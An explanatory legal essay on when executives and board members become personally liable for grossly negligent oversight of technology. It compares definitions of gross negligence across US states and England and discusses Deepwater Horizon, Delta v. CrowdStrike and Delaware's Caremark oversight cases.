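# Personal Liability of Executives and Boards for Grossly Negligent Oversight of Technology

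## How a company's harm can become an executive's liability

Personal liability means that executives and directors are themselves legally responsible for harm their company causes. When a firm's software fails or an intruder copies its customers' records, the firm normally pays the compensation and fines, and its chief executive and board members pay nothing. *Corporate Governance 2026* (Fontenot, Broder and colleagues, 2026), a guide for practising lawyers, gives the usual US position that officers and directors are not liable for their company's violations unless they took a direct part in the wrongdoing or completely neglected their duty to supervise. Courts and legislatures have set very different standards for how serious that neglect must be, and the standard depends partly on who is suing.

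### The company as a separate person

In law, a company is a person in its own right that owns property, signs contracts, owes debts and appears in court under its own name. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Dewberry Group, Inc. v. Dewberry Engineers Inc.* (2025) illustrates how strictly American judges keep that separation. A trial court had found a property company liable for trademark infringement. Because one man owned both the company and its affiliates, the court treated them all as a single entity and included the affiliates' profits in an award of nearly $43 million. The justices unanimously threw out the award because nobody had sued the affiliates, and having the same owner did not make them part of the company that was sued. Judges can "pierce the corporate veil", meaning disregard the separation, but they do so rarely, and mostly to stop people from using companies to hide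 fraud.

Shareholders therefore have limited liability, which means they can generally lose only what they invested. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* frees them from the company's debts unless the charter provides otherwise or their own conduct makes them liable. Delaware's rules matter well beyond the state because two-thirds of publicly traded US companies have incorporated there, according to Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law*.

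That protection is for shareholders and does not, by itself, cover a manager who commits a wrong. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Assn.* (1986), the Supreme Court of California explained that the corporate form shields shareholders from liability for the company's acts, and officers from liability on its contracts, but "was never intended to insulate officers from liability for their own tortious conduct". A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or trespass, for which the injured person can claim damages. For example, a driver who negligently runs someone over on company business can still be personally liable.

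### What directors and officers can see and control

A director sits on the board, which oversees the company but does not run it day to day. An officer is a senior manager with delegated power, such as the chief executive or chief information security officer. Under the Delaware Code, the board manages the business or directs its management, and the bylaws or a board resolution set the officers' titles and duties.

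In practice, officers manage the company. Laster (2023), ruling for Delaware's Court of Chancery in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, cited an estimate that boards meet roughly six to ten times a year, while senior officers work continuously. He concluded that officers are far better placed to spot trouble than part-time directors. Among officers, a chief executive is normally responsible for the whole company, while a head of personnel or security is responsible mainly for one part of it.

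In a technology business, the people who know about a risk often lack the power to fix it. The security chief sees the alerts, the list of unpatched machines and the results of test break-ins. The chief executive sees what the security chief chooses to pass on, but has powers the security chief lacks, such as setting the budget and the launch date and deciding whether to keep an old system running for another year. Directors may see a page or two on cyber risk each quarter, and a sound warning may never reach them. They can ask questions, hire an outside tester or dismiss the chief executive, but they cannot fix the systems themselves.

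Delaware's code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. Laster pointed out that a board can therefore escape liability when the officer who withheld information from it does not. Legislators can also require companies to keep their leaders informed. California, as Fontenot and colleagues describe, now obliges large developers of the most advanced AI models to share whistleblowers' reports, and the company's responses, with officers and directors every quarter. A director who has received such a report will find it harder to plead ignorance.

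### Duties to the company

*The Delaware Way*, an account of the law on the state's own website, describes two duties that directors owe. Delaware's courts have held that officers owe the same duties. The duty of care requires them to act with the attention a reasonable person in the same post would give. For a board, this means looking at the information that matters to a decision and reading management's version of it critically. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves. Directors must also, as part of this duty, make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them.

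Courts enforce the duty of care leniently. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that a business decision was informed and honest, and they do not second-guess it merely because it turned out badly. *The Delaware Way* argues that this leniency serves shareholders, because they want directors to take sensible risks, and directors who feared a lawsuit over every failure would stop doing so. Delaware judges therefore normally intervene only for gross negligence, which is a drastic departure from what a careful person in that position would do.

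Executives and directors owe both duties to the company and its shareholders, so a customer whose data leaks needs another legal basis for holding them personally liable.

### Four routes to a person

| Route | Who brings the case | To whom the leader owed the duty | Who gets the money | What the case requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative suit | Shareholders, in the company's name | The company and its shareholders | The company | A breach of the duty of care or loyalty; for failed oversight in Delaware, bad faith |
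| Tort suit | The injured third party | The injured third party | The injured third party | The leader's own part in the harm and, in a negligence case, unreasonable conduct |
| Regulator's action | A public agency | The public, under a statute | Usually the treasury, sometimes victims | Whatever the statute lists |
| Prosecution | The state | The public, under criminal law | The state, through fines; sometimes victims | Every element of the offence, beyond reasonable doubt |

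Under the Delaware Supreme Court's *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, Inc.* (2004), whether a suit is derivative depends on who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery. If the company is the answer to both, the claim belongs to the company, and its board decides whether to bring it. A shareholder who wants to sue anyway must show that the board wrongly refused to sue or that asking it would have been futile. Laster thought this hurdle, rather than any weakness in the legal theory, protects officers from a flood of such suits. His own McDonald's case supports that view. In January 2023 he held that the company's head of personnel owed a duty of oversight and that the shareholders had adequately alleged a breach. Within weeks, the law firm Duane Morris (2023) reported, the claim failed because the shareholders had not shown futility, and the executive never had to pay on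 it. A bankruptcy trustee, who takes over a failed company's claims, does not face that obstacle.

Some derivative claims can succeed without proof of bad faith. Under a line of Delaware authority that Laster followed, an officer can be liable for gross negligence in failing to pass important information up to the board. A company's charter may contain an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. The Delaware Code lets such a clause cover officers too, but not in claims by the company or on its behalf. A careless officer is therefore more exposed to damages in a derivative claim than an equally careless director.

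In a tort suit, the claimant sues over his or her own injury. Under the general American rule, which *Loeffler v. McShane* repeats from Pennsylvania's highest court, an officer is personally liable for a company's tort only if he or she took part in it. Courts differ on what counts as taking part. The Supreme Court of California includes directors who authorised or directed the harmful act, and those who negligently failed to act on a hazard under their control that they knew about or reasonably should have known about. The court gave the example of a sawmill whose manager warned the president that a line was badly secured and might fall, as it had before. The president did nothing, and was liable when the line fell on someone. The claimant must also show that an ordinarily prudent person with the same knowledge would have acted differently.

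The business judgment rule does not decide such a case, because it governs duties to the company. Under the California court's ruling, directors still escape liability if they reasonably followed expert advice or reasonably left the matter to a subordinate better placed to deal with it. Delaware seems stricter towards claimants. According to Morris James' *Superior Court Explains When Officer Is Liable For Tort*, a law firm's note on a 2015 ruling, an officer is not liable merely for knowing of the wrong, but can be liable for encouraging it. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Non-Statutory Liability of Directors and Officers* describes the law in Canada as unsettled, with conflicting lines of cases that are unlikely to be reconciled soon.

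What regulators must prove depends on the statute they are enforcing. For example, T. Markus Funk and Carolyn Pelling Gurland write in Bloomberg Government's *C-Suite's Rising Legal Exposure Demands Stronger Safeguards* (2025) that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what public companies tell investors, has pursued finance chiefs and compliance officers on the ground that they "caused" inaccurate disclosures or failures of internal control. They see a trend towards punishing leaders for what they should have known as well as for what they knew. Both are defence lawyers urging companies to protect themselves, and they list powers and policies more than results, so their talk of a "paradigm shift" deserves some caution.

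A prosecution can end in prison, and insurance cannot protect an executive from that. The standard of proof is the highest of the four, and most offences require a guilty state of mind, although the responsible corporate officer doctrine removes that requirement for certain American public-welfare offences. The company's interests may also diverge from the executive's at this point. Funk and Gurland write that the Justice Department under President Biden told companies seeking credit for cooperation to identify everyone involved in the misconduct, whatever their rank, and they find the same emphasis on individuals under President Trump.

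### One breach, two claims

Suppose a company supplies hospitals with record-keeping software and stores patients' files on its own machines. In March its security chief writes to the chief executive that a backup server is open to the internet. The chief executive puts off the repair until after a product launch. In June someone copies the files.

The shareholders complain that she damaged the company, which has had to notify patients and settle with hospitals, has lost contracts, and has seen its shares fall. But the shareholders lost money only because the company did, so under the *Tooley* questions the claim belongs to the company, which would receive any damages. The shareholders must show that she breached a duty to the company, and she will reply that the business judgment rule protects decisions like weighing a repair against a launch.

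Some patients have had money stolen, and others now know that strangers can read their diagnoses. Their claim depends on a duty she owed to them, not on whether she ran the company well, and any damages would go to them. Her answer about the launch helps her much less here, because the question is whether a prudent person who had read that memo would have left the server open. However, the Supreme Court of California noted that courts had mostly confined this kind of personal liability to physical injury, as opposed to financial loss, and a leaked file seldom causes physical injury.

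When one person brings both claims, one can proceed while the other fails. Frances T., the claimant in the California case, was a resident of her condominium and a member of its owners' association. The directors knew of a wave of crime and of complaints about poor lighting, and an intruder had already burgled her home. They nevertheless ordered her to disconnect the outdoor lights she had put up for protection, and on the night she obeyed, an attacker raped and robbed her. The court let her negligence claim against the directors go ahead. It rejected her claim that they had breached their duty to her as a member, because that duty was to enforce the association's rules, which they had done.

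### The ladder of fault

Lawyers rank carelessness and more serious faults by degree, and the software company's chief executive could commit any of them. Ordinary negligence is taking less care than a reasonable person in the same job would, as when she skims the memo and misses the line about the server. Gross negligence is carelessness far worse than an ordinary lapse, such as never asking who looks after the patients' files. Legal systems differ on whether it also requires awareness of the risk. Recklessness is going ahead despite knowing of a serious and unjustified risk, as when she reads the memo, understands it and leaves the server open anyway. Bad faith is knowingly failing to do one's duty, rather than doing it badly, as when she decides not to supervise security at all and tells the security chief to stop writing to her.

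The last two are similar, and a court might classify the same facts as either. The classification matters because Delaware treats bad faith as a breach of the duty of loyalty, which no exculpation clause can excuse.

An injured outsider in California may need to prove only ordinary negligence about a hazard the leader controlled. A Delaware shareholder alleging failed oversight must prove bad faith, while a prosecutor relying on the responsible corporate officer doctrine need not show that the officer knew about the violation. Each rule has its defenders, who disagree about how serious a leader's fault must be before he or she is personally liable.

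## What gross negligence means

Gross negligence is the hardest of these faults to define. Courts use the phrase to decide whether a director loses the protection of the business judgment rule, whether a customer can sue despite signing a waiver, and whether a polluter pays a higher fine, but they do not always give it the same meaning. In its ruling on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2014) quoted a legal encyclopedia that calls gross negligence "a nebulous term" with many definitions. The definitions differ mainly in whether they require awareness of the risk.

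### Definitions that do not require awareness

In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the Supreme Court of California defined gross negligence as either taking hardly any care or "an extreme departure from the ordinary standard". Katie Janeway, a 14-year-old with epilepsy, had drowned at a city summer camp. The city knew about her seizures and had assigned a counsellor to watch her in the water. The counsellor saw her have a mild seizure, watched her for about 45 minutes, let her swim, and then looked away for no more than 15 seconds. Katie's mother had signed a form releasing the city from claims for negligence. The court held that a release for a recreational programme generally cannot cover gross negligence, so the parents' suit could continue.

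Under California's definition, a jury compares the conduct with ordinary care and does not have to find that anyone saw the danger. The court defined recklessness separately, as intentionally doing something so dangerous that the person knows, or should know, that harm is highly probable.

English civil courts traditionally did not recognise gross negligence. Mondaq's *This is not another article about Macondo* quotes a 1951 judgment that a man is either negligent or he is not. But companies write the phrase into contracts, often to say when a limit on liability stops applying, so judges have had to interpret it. In *The Hellespont Ardent*, a 1990s shipping case also known as *Red Sea Tankers*, the judge took it to cover both people who appreciated the risk and those who showed "serious disregard of or indifference to an obvious risk". The High Court followed him in *Camarata Property v Credit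 Suisse* (2011), where an investor sued the bank that had advised it after losing money on Lehman Brothers notes. The judge thought gross negligence differed from ordinary negligence in degree, not in kind. An English executive can therefore be grossly negligent under a contract without having noticed the risk, provided it was obvious. The criminal offence of gross negligence manslaughter has its own test.

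American criminal law more explicitly uses awareness of risk to separate recklessness from negligence. The Model Penal Code, a template published by the American Law Institute in 1962 and partly adopted by many states, treats people as reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. It treats them as negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. In both cases the conduct must be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Criminal negligence under the Code is therefore close to what a California court would call gross negligence in a civil case.

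### Definitions close to recklessness

New York's courts set a higher standard, at least when a contract limits liability. In *Colnaghi, USA, Ltd. v. Jewelers Prot. Servs., Ltd* (1993), burglars stole 20 paintings from a Manhattan art gallery after entering through a skylight that the gallery's alarm company had left unprotected. An expert for the gallery called the lack of protection a "major vulnerability" at a likely point of entry and said the system fell far below professional standards. The New York Court of Appeals still dismissed the gallery's $10 million claim. It held that gross negligence in this setting "differs in kind, not only degree" from ordinary negligence, and means reckless disregard for others' rights or conduct that "smacks" of intentional wrongdoing. The court conceded that leaving the skylight unprotected might count as gross negligence "as used elsewhere".

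There is a reasonable argument for this strictness. An alarm company charges a modest fee and does not agree to insure the paintings, while the gallery knows their value and can buy insurance. If every serious lapse voided the waiver, it would give the company little protection. The argument is weaker when the victim signed nothing, as with patients whose hospital chose the software.

Florida, which has sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defines gross negligence in its punitive damages statute, section 768.72. Punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant and come on top of compensation. A jury can award them only on clear and convincing evidence that the defendant was "personally guilty" of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Gross negligence means conduct so reckless or careless that it amounted to "a conscious disregard or indifference" to the life, safety or rights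 of the people exposed to it. The wording does not make clear whether the indifference must also be conscious. Intentional misconduct clearly requires actual knowledge that the conduct was wrong and that injury was highly probable.

Equating gross negligence with recklessness does not fully settle whether a person must be aware of the danger, because American civil courts have also used a wide definition of recklessness. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law that the Louisiana court quoted, treats a person as reckless if they know the facts that make a situation dangerous and deliberately go ahead. It also includes a person who knows those facts, or has reason to know them, but fails to appreciate the danger when a reasonable person would. This definition covers only risks of physical harm, so it does not fit most data leaks well.

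### Delaware's definition for directors and officers

Delaware judges have long defined gross negligence as "reckless indifference" to or "deliberate disregard" of the stockholders as a group, or action "without the bounds of reason". *Potter v. Pohlad* (1997) traces this definition to the Delaware Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* and notes that Delaware's own courts had admitted they lacked a clear standard.

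In *McPadden v. Sidhu*, Chandler (2008) tried to clarify what gross negligence means. According to the complaint, the board of i2 Technologies, a software company, decided to sell a subsidiary and put a vice-president, Anthony Dubreville, in charge of finding buyers. The directors knew he wanted to buy it himself. He did not approach the subsidiary's direct competitors, one of which had earlier offered up to $25 million. The company's bankers valued the business at $3 million to $10.8 million, using projections from Dubreville's team. The board accepted $3 million from his group, which resold the business two years later for more than $25 million.

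Chandler thought it obvious that the directors should have considered what they already knew, and held that the complaint described gross negligence. He did not find bad faith, because the shareholder had not adequately alleged that the directors consciously disregarded their duties. The company's exculpation clause therefore ended the case against them. The clause did not cover officers, so the claim against Dubreville went ahead.

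Chandler's reasoning makes Delaware unusual. He explained that the state's Supreme Court had reclassified conscious neglect of one's responsibilities as bad faith, which left gross negligence covering only reckless indifference and irrational action. A Delaware director who knows that she is neglecting her duty therefore acts in bad faith rather than with gross negligence, while in New York the same knowledge would help to prove gross negligence. Chandler called the distinction "sometimes fine", and judges have not entirely adopted his narrower wording. *When the Safe Harbor Is Not Safe* (2026), a note by the law firm Goodwin on the merger case *Dodiya v. Franklin*, shows that the Court of Chancery was still using the old formula, which includes "deliberate disregard", in August 2026.

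The classification can decide a case. According to a summary by the law firm Wachtell Lipton, another ruling that month dismissed oversight claims against Boeing's directors because even gross negligence would not have been enough to support them. For bank executives, the definition of gross negligence can vary by state because the federal statute on failed banks adopts the state's definition.

### Deepwater Horizon and the chain of lapses

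In April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven men died and oil ran into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Under the Clean Water Act, BP faced a maximum penalty of about $1,100 a barrel, or nearly $4,300 if the spill resulted from "gross negligence or willful misconduct". The government argued that gross negligence was an extreme departure from the care required, or a failure to take even slight care, while BP argued that it also required actual awareness of the risk (Van Hende and Wawryk, *Gross Negligence under the US Clean Water Act and General Maritime Law*, 2014).

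Judge Carl Barbier agreed with the government. He reasoned that gross negligence and wilful misconduct must mean different things because Congress had listed them separately, and both sides accepted that recklessness belonged under wilful misconduct. Congress had also replaced an older phrase, "willful negligence", with "gross negligence", which suggested that it wanted a lower threshold. But a recent appeal decision had left the point unclear, so Barbier also tested BP's conduct against the stricter standard of recklessness.

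Much of the ruling concerned one safety test. Before leaving the well, the crew lowered its pressure and watched to see whether it built up again, which would mean oil or gas was leaking in. Pressure on the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. Don Vidrine, BP's supervisor on the rig, declared the test a success, although he later told investigators the results had looked "squirrely". About an hour later Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston, told him the test could not count as a success. Their call ended roughly 36 minutes before the oil and gas passed the point where the crew could easily have contained them. Neither man ordered a new test, and Vidrine told the crew to carry on.

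Barbier found this grossly negligent on either definition because the possible harm was enormous, the test was simple to read, and repeating it was an "extremely light burden". He cited an 1822 opinion by Justice Joseph Story for the principle that the law requires more care when more is at stake. Story wrote that leaving a bag of apples unguarded in the street is ordinary neglect, but leaving a bag of jewels there is gross negligence.

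He then reached the same conclusion on a separate ground. Even if misreading the test was only ordinary negligence, he found that BP had committed a series of negligent acts that together amounted to gross negligence. It had drilled the last 100 feet with little or no safety margin, skipped a check on the cement although the people and equipment for it were already on the rig, and allowed other work that made the well harder to monitor. He attributed three of the eight lapses to a desire for profit.

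Scientific American's *BP Ruling Raises Liability Stakes for High-Risk Industries* quotes Blaine LeCesne, a civil procedure specialist, who compared this to the police stopping someone so often that a misdemeanour becomes a felony. The rule was less mechanical than that comparison suggests, because BP's lapses all bore on the same hazard and its staff knew that the earlier ones had made the last test more important. An unpatched server, a missing password check and an ignored alarm might combine in the same way if all three affected the security of the same files, but eight unrelated faults in eight systems would make a much weaker case.

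The ruling is a limited guide to gross negligence. Van Hende and Wawryk point out that because Barbier also found BP reckless, it is hard to tell from his decision what conduct would be grossly negligent without being reckless. A trial judge's ruling also does not bind other courts. BP asked Barbier to change the findings, but he refused, according to a later order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015). BP appealed, then settled with the government in 2015.

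More importantly for executives, Barbier held the company responsible for its employees' gross negligence whatever their rank, so he could add up the mistakes of several people. A court considering a chief executive's personal liability would have to ask how many of those mistakes she made or knew about.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers a defective update to its security software, Falcon. The update crashed computers around the world, and Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights. Delta sued CrowdStrike, but not its executives, in a Georgia state court. On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025).

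Georgia's code defines gross negligence as the absence of the care that even an inattentive person with common sense would take. This is closer to California's definition than to New York's. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike had skipped even minimal testing and had not released the update in stages, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. A staged release goes to a few machines first, so that a fault does limited damage.

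The judge gave weight to Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. She also noted that CrowdStrike's president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong", as AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reported. The testing allegation matters more because an executive can apologise for an honest mistake, but it is hard to explain why a company would not try an update on one machine before sending it to everybody.

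The judge was deciding only whether Delta's allegations, if true, could support the claim. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* notes that Georgia's test at this stage is even more lenient than the federal one, and that a judge may not dismiss a case unless certain that no claim is possible. She allowed the gross negligence claim to proceed but dismissed others, including fraud, and indicated that the contract might cap any damages.

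Two related matters have ended without settling that question. In June 2025 a federal court in Texas dismissed a suit by airline passengers against CrowdStrike (2025) because federal airline law overrode their state-law claims. The US government has also closed its inquiry into the disruption at Delta, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

### A $400,000 fix

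Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for ordinary negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

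Suppose the hospital-records company can repair its exposed server for $400,000. Without the repair, there is a 5% chance of a breach over the next year, and a breach would cost outsiders $40 million. The expected loss is 0.05 × $40 million, or $2 million. That is five times the price of the repair, so skipping the repair is negligent. It would still be negligent at any probability above 1%, where the expected loss equals $400,000.

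Repairs seldom remove a risk completely, so a company should compare a repair's cost with how much it reduces the risk. If this repair cut the chance of a breach from 5% to 2%, it would save an expected $1.2 million and still be worth doing. If it cut the chance only to 4.5%, it would save an expected $200,000, and a careful company could reasonably spend the money on something else.

The formula also counts losses that do not appear in the company's accounts. If a breach would cost the company itself only $5 million, its own expected loss is $250,000. A chief executive thinking only of shareholders would then save money by skipping the repair, but doing so would still be negligent towards the patients.

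Hand's formula has no threshold for gross negligence. The best link is a comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which Barbier quoted, that conduct is substantially worse than ordinary negligence when the risk outweighs the burden by a sufficiently large margin. Courts have not fixed a ratio, and five to one might not be enough on its own. If the repair were a $400 change of a default password, the ratio would be 5,000 to one, and the omission would be hard to call an ordinary lapse.

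What people knew can matter more than the arithmetic. The table gives the predicted classification of the chief executive's conduct on four versions of the facts. The Model Penal Code column describes only her state of mind, and a prosecutor would also need an offence that fits.

| Facts | California | New York, where a contract limits liability | Delaware, duty to the company | Model Penal Code |
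|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could reasonably have found the flaw | Not negligent | Not negligent | No breach | No fault |
| Nobody knew, because nobody checked | Negligent; gross if there was hardly any security | Probably only negligent | Gross only in an extreme case | At most criminally negligent |
| She deferred the repair after two written warnings | Probably gross | Arguable | Gross if she hardly considered them | Reckless if she understood the risk and the deferral was a gross deviation |
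| She also hid the warnings from the board | Gross, perhaps reckless | Probably gross | Probably bad faith | Probably reckless |

The main objection to requiring awareness, shown in the second row, is that a chief executive who never orders a security test faces less risk of liability than one who orders a test and reads the results. California's definition reduces that advantage because failing to check can itself be an extreme departure from ordinary care.

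In the third row, two warnings do not by themselves establish gross negligence in New York. In the Appellate Division's *Consumers Distributing Co. v. Baker Protective Services, Inc.* (1994), an alarm company's employee twice failed to respond to a signal of a possible burglary, despite an hourly audible reminder. The court called this clearly negligent but not grossly negligent. The chief executive's position is worse if the memos included the 5% and $40 million figures, because she then made a decision about a risk that someone had explained to her.

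Her reasons for waiting would matter too. If the 5% is spread evenly over the year, a three-week delay adds an expected loss of about $115,000. If an immediate repair would wreck a product launch worth far more than that, and she has the server taken offline at night until the repair is done, she has taken some care and has a respectable defence. If she postpones the repair indefinitely and does nothing else, she has taken no care and has no such defence.

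Hiding the warnings suggests that she understood them and prevents the directors from stepping in, though it does not immediately make the server more dangerous. If the security chief hid them from her instead, most of the blame would move to him. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery court lets bankruptcy admin press suit against ex pharma DOs* (2025) reports on a 2025 Delaware case with a similar allegation, in which the judge let a claim proceed against a drug company's former chief executive and chief science officer because they might have known of red flags and failed to report them to the board.

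### The evidence courts look for

Warnings are most damaging to a defendant when they are specific and arrive while there is still time to act, as with Hafle's call to Vidrine. A general memo about increasing cyber risk would prove much less than one with the name of the server and the date by which it needed repair.

Breaking its own rules can also count against a company. The New York Appellate Digest describes a 2019 case, *COPASA v. Bank of Nova Scotia*, about a toll-road bid that was too low because someone had used the wrong date to calculate income. The bank had fired key people overseeing the bid, had not followed its own review policy, and had departed from industry standards, all of which the court treated as signs of gross negligence. In *Dodiya*, the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a board that had restored a man's access to confidential information while negotiating a merger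 with his father's company. The judge found that the complaint described "reckless indifference to its own safeguards against a known leak", but she did not decide that the directors were liable.

Omitting a basic control, such as testing an update before release, is stronger evidence of gross negligence than omitting an advanced one. But *Colnaghi* shows that an expert's opinion that a system fell far below industry practice may not be enough in New York without some sign of recklessness. Refusing a cheap precaution helps to indicate recklessness, especially if the records show that someone proposed it and a manager rejected it to save time or money.

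A disastrous outcome is, by itself, weak evidence of gross negligence. Barbier contrasted BP's conduct with that of a tool operator in an earlier Louisiana case, who failed to check that a valve was pinned before the well blew out. The appeal court did not find gross negligence, partly because no evidence showed that an operator would have expected that valve to contribute to a blowout.

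## Liability only for bad faith, the Delaware rule

Barbier did not treat the scale of a disaster as proof of gross negligence. Delaware's judges protect directors even more, because shareholders who sue a board for failing to supervise the company must prove bad faith, not just gross negligence. Zurn (2026) applied this rule in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* on August 13 when she dismissed a suit against Boeing's directors and officers. The suit arose after one of the company's jets lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, at 15,000 feet.

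### The case for the rule

A judge who knows how a disaster happened can nearly always find a warning of it in the company's files. Boeing's shareholders obtained three years of board papers and filled 95 pages with reports they called red flags, covering subjects from inexperienced workers to poor control of tools. Investigators had by then established that workers left four bolts out of the door plug, which makes a report about inexperienced workers look like a warning of the accident. But the directors had read it alongside reports on many other risks. In a 2009 ruling on Citigroup's mortgage losses, which Zurn quoted, Chandler wrote that it was "almost impossible for a court, in hindsight," to say whether directors had judged a business risk properly.

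Defenders also want directors to take worthwhile risks. William Allen, who headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, wrote in *Gagliardi v. TriFoods International* (1996) that shareholders "don't want (or shouldn't rationally want) directors to be risk averse". Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so a single failure costs them little. A director cannot spread the risk of a lawsuit in the same way and receives only a small part of any gain.

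Suppose a project has a 60% chance of earning $100 million and a 40% chance of losing $50 million. On average it gains $40 million, and an investor with shares in fifty companies with projects like this wants them all to go ahead. But if a court could make a director who earns $300,000 a year repay the loss, she would be wise to vote against the project or leave the board, because even a 1% chance of owing $50 million is an expected cost of $500,000. Allen thought a demanding test of liability would make "board service by qualified persons more likely".

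The Florida Bar Business Law Section's *Director Oversight in Florida Getting the Balance Right* warns that directors who fear liability may spend too much time and money on monitoring, and that plaintiffs hoping for a settlement could bring meritless suits after every corporate failure.

These are good reasons for leniency between shareholders and the directors they elect, but they are weaker when the loss falls on somebody else. An airline passenger cannot diversify away the risk of a crash. Even a diversified investor gains nothing from a software supplier's carelessness if he also owns shares in the businesses it damages.

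Delaware's judges accept that the argument about risk does not extend to breaking the law. Zurn quoted a 2023 ruling on this point: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Directors may take risks on a new product, but they may not violate a regulation because the fine is cheaper than compliance. Judges have therefore largely confined oversight liability to violations of law, so it is somewhat unclear how they would treat data breaches.

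### How the duty of oversight developed

In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors could trust their employees until something gave them cause for suspicion. Allis-Chalmers, a maker of electrical equipment with more than 31,000 employees, and four of its managers had pleaded guilty to fixing prices. Shareholders argued that the board should have had a system for catching such crimes, especially as federal regulators had taken action against the company over pricing in 1937. The court disagreed, holding that directors had no duty to install a "corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect.

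A board could protect itself under that rule by learning very little. Allen read the precedent narrowly in *In re Caremark* (1996), the case for which the duty of oversight is also called the *Caremark* duty. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after an investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Its shareholders had sued the directors and agreed to settle, and Allen had to decide whether the settlement was fair.

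He wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that they receive information about the company, including whether it is obeying the law. But he said that only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would establish a lack of good faith. He considered the shareholders' claims weak and approved a settlement that gave the company better procedures and no money from the directors. *Duty of Oversight* (Ervine, 2026) quotes his remark that such a claim is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

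As the Florida Bar Business Law Section explains, Allen had placed oversight within the duty of care, and exculpation clauses already freed directors from paying damages for breaches of that duty. Directors could therefore have ignored his new obligation without personal liability. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court moved oversight into the duty of loyalty, which exculpation clauses cannot cover. This made damages possible but required shareholders to prove disloyalty.

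The shareholders in *Stone* could not show bad faith. Employees of AmSouth, a bank, had failed to report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties. But its board had set up a reasonable reporting system, and the court would not hold the directors liable for employees' failure to use it properly.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was the first major sign that a shareholder could get further. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria bacteria, which killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received worrying inspection results for years, but the board's minutes contained no sign that the directors had heard of them.

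Blue Bell argued that it followed government food-safety rules and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected this defence. Chief Justice Leo Strine's opinion, reported in *Stockholder Suit Against Blue Bell Revived* (Pusey, 2019), found it reasonable to infer that the board had failed to set up any system for monitoring food safety. He considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that sells only ice cream. He did not lower the standard to negligence. He wrote that a board "must make a good faith effort to exercise its duty of care", and failing to make that effort is disloyal.

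### No system, or an ignored red flag

Since *Stone*, shareholders have had two ways to win an oversight claim. They can show that the directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system", or that the directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor what it produced. McLaughlin and McGovern (2020) describe two versions of conscious failure. In one, directors know that the company's controls are inadequate and could allow illegal or harmful conduct, but choose to do nothing. In the other, they receive clear notice of serious irregularities, usually from management, and deliberately ignore it.

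A claim that the company storing hospitals' records had no oversight system might succeed if its board never put security on the agenda and never asked any officer to report on it. Protecting patients' files is so central to this business that a judge could infer the directors knew they were neglecting their job. If they had asked for a yearly report and received a poor one, the system would be bad, and perhaps grossly negligent, but the directors would have tried to oversee security.

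Suppose the memo about the exposed server reached the board. If the directors read it, understood that leaving the server open broke the law, and did nothing, they ignored a red flag. They probably didn't ignore it if they ordered a repair plan, even one that turned out to be slow and ineffective. Zurn quoted an earlier court, which saw "a vast difference" between a flawed effort and a conscious disregard of duty.

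Directors who make a sincere but incompetent effort are therefore not liable under either kind of claim. The claims now rest on the duty of loyalty, and a director who honestly believes that she is doing her duty may be careless but is not disloyal. Because shareholders must show disloyalty, they rely heavily on board minutes. Directors seldom record a decision to neglect their responsibilities, so a judge must usually infer it from what they heard and what they did next.

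*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by Yim, Cohen and Weiden, finds four conditions in Zurn's ruling that a warning must meet to count as a red flag. The directors must have seen the warning. It must have shown so clear a need to act that ignoring it implied a conscious disregard of duty. It must also have pointed to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm, and it must have concerned more than a routine business risk.

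### How exculpation works

Delaware's legislature first allowed exculpation clauses in 1986, a year after *Van Gorkom* exposed directors to personal liability for gross negligence in selling their company. Under section 102(b)(7) of the state's corporation law, these clauses cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law or an improper personal benefit. For directors, they also cannot cover unlawful dividends.

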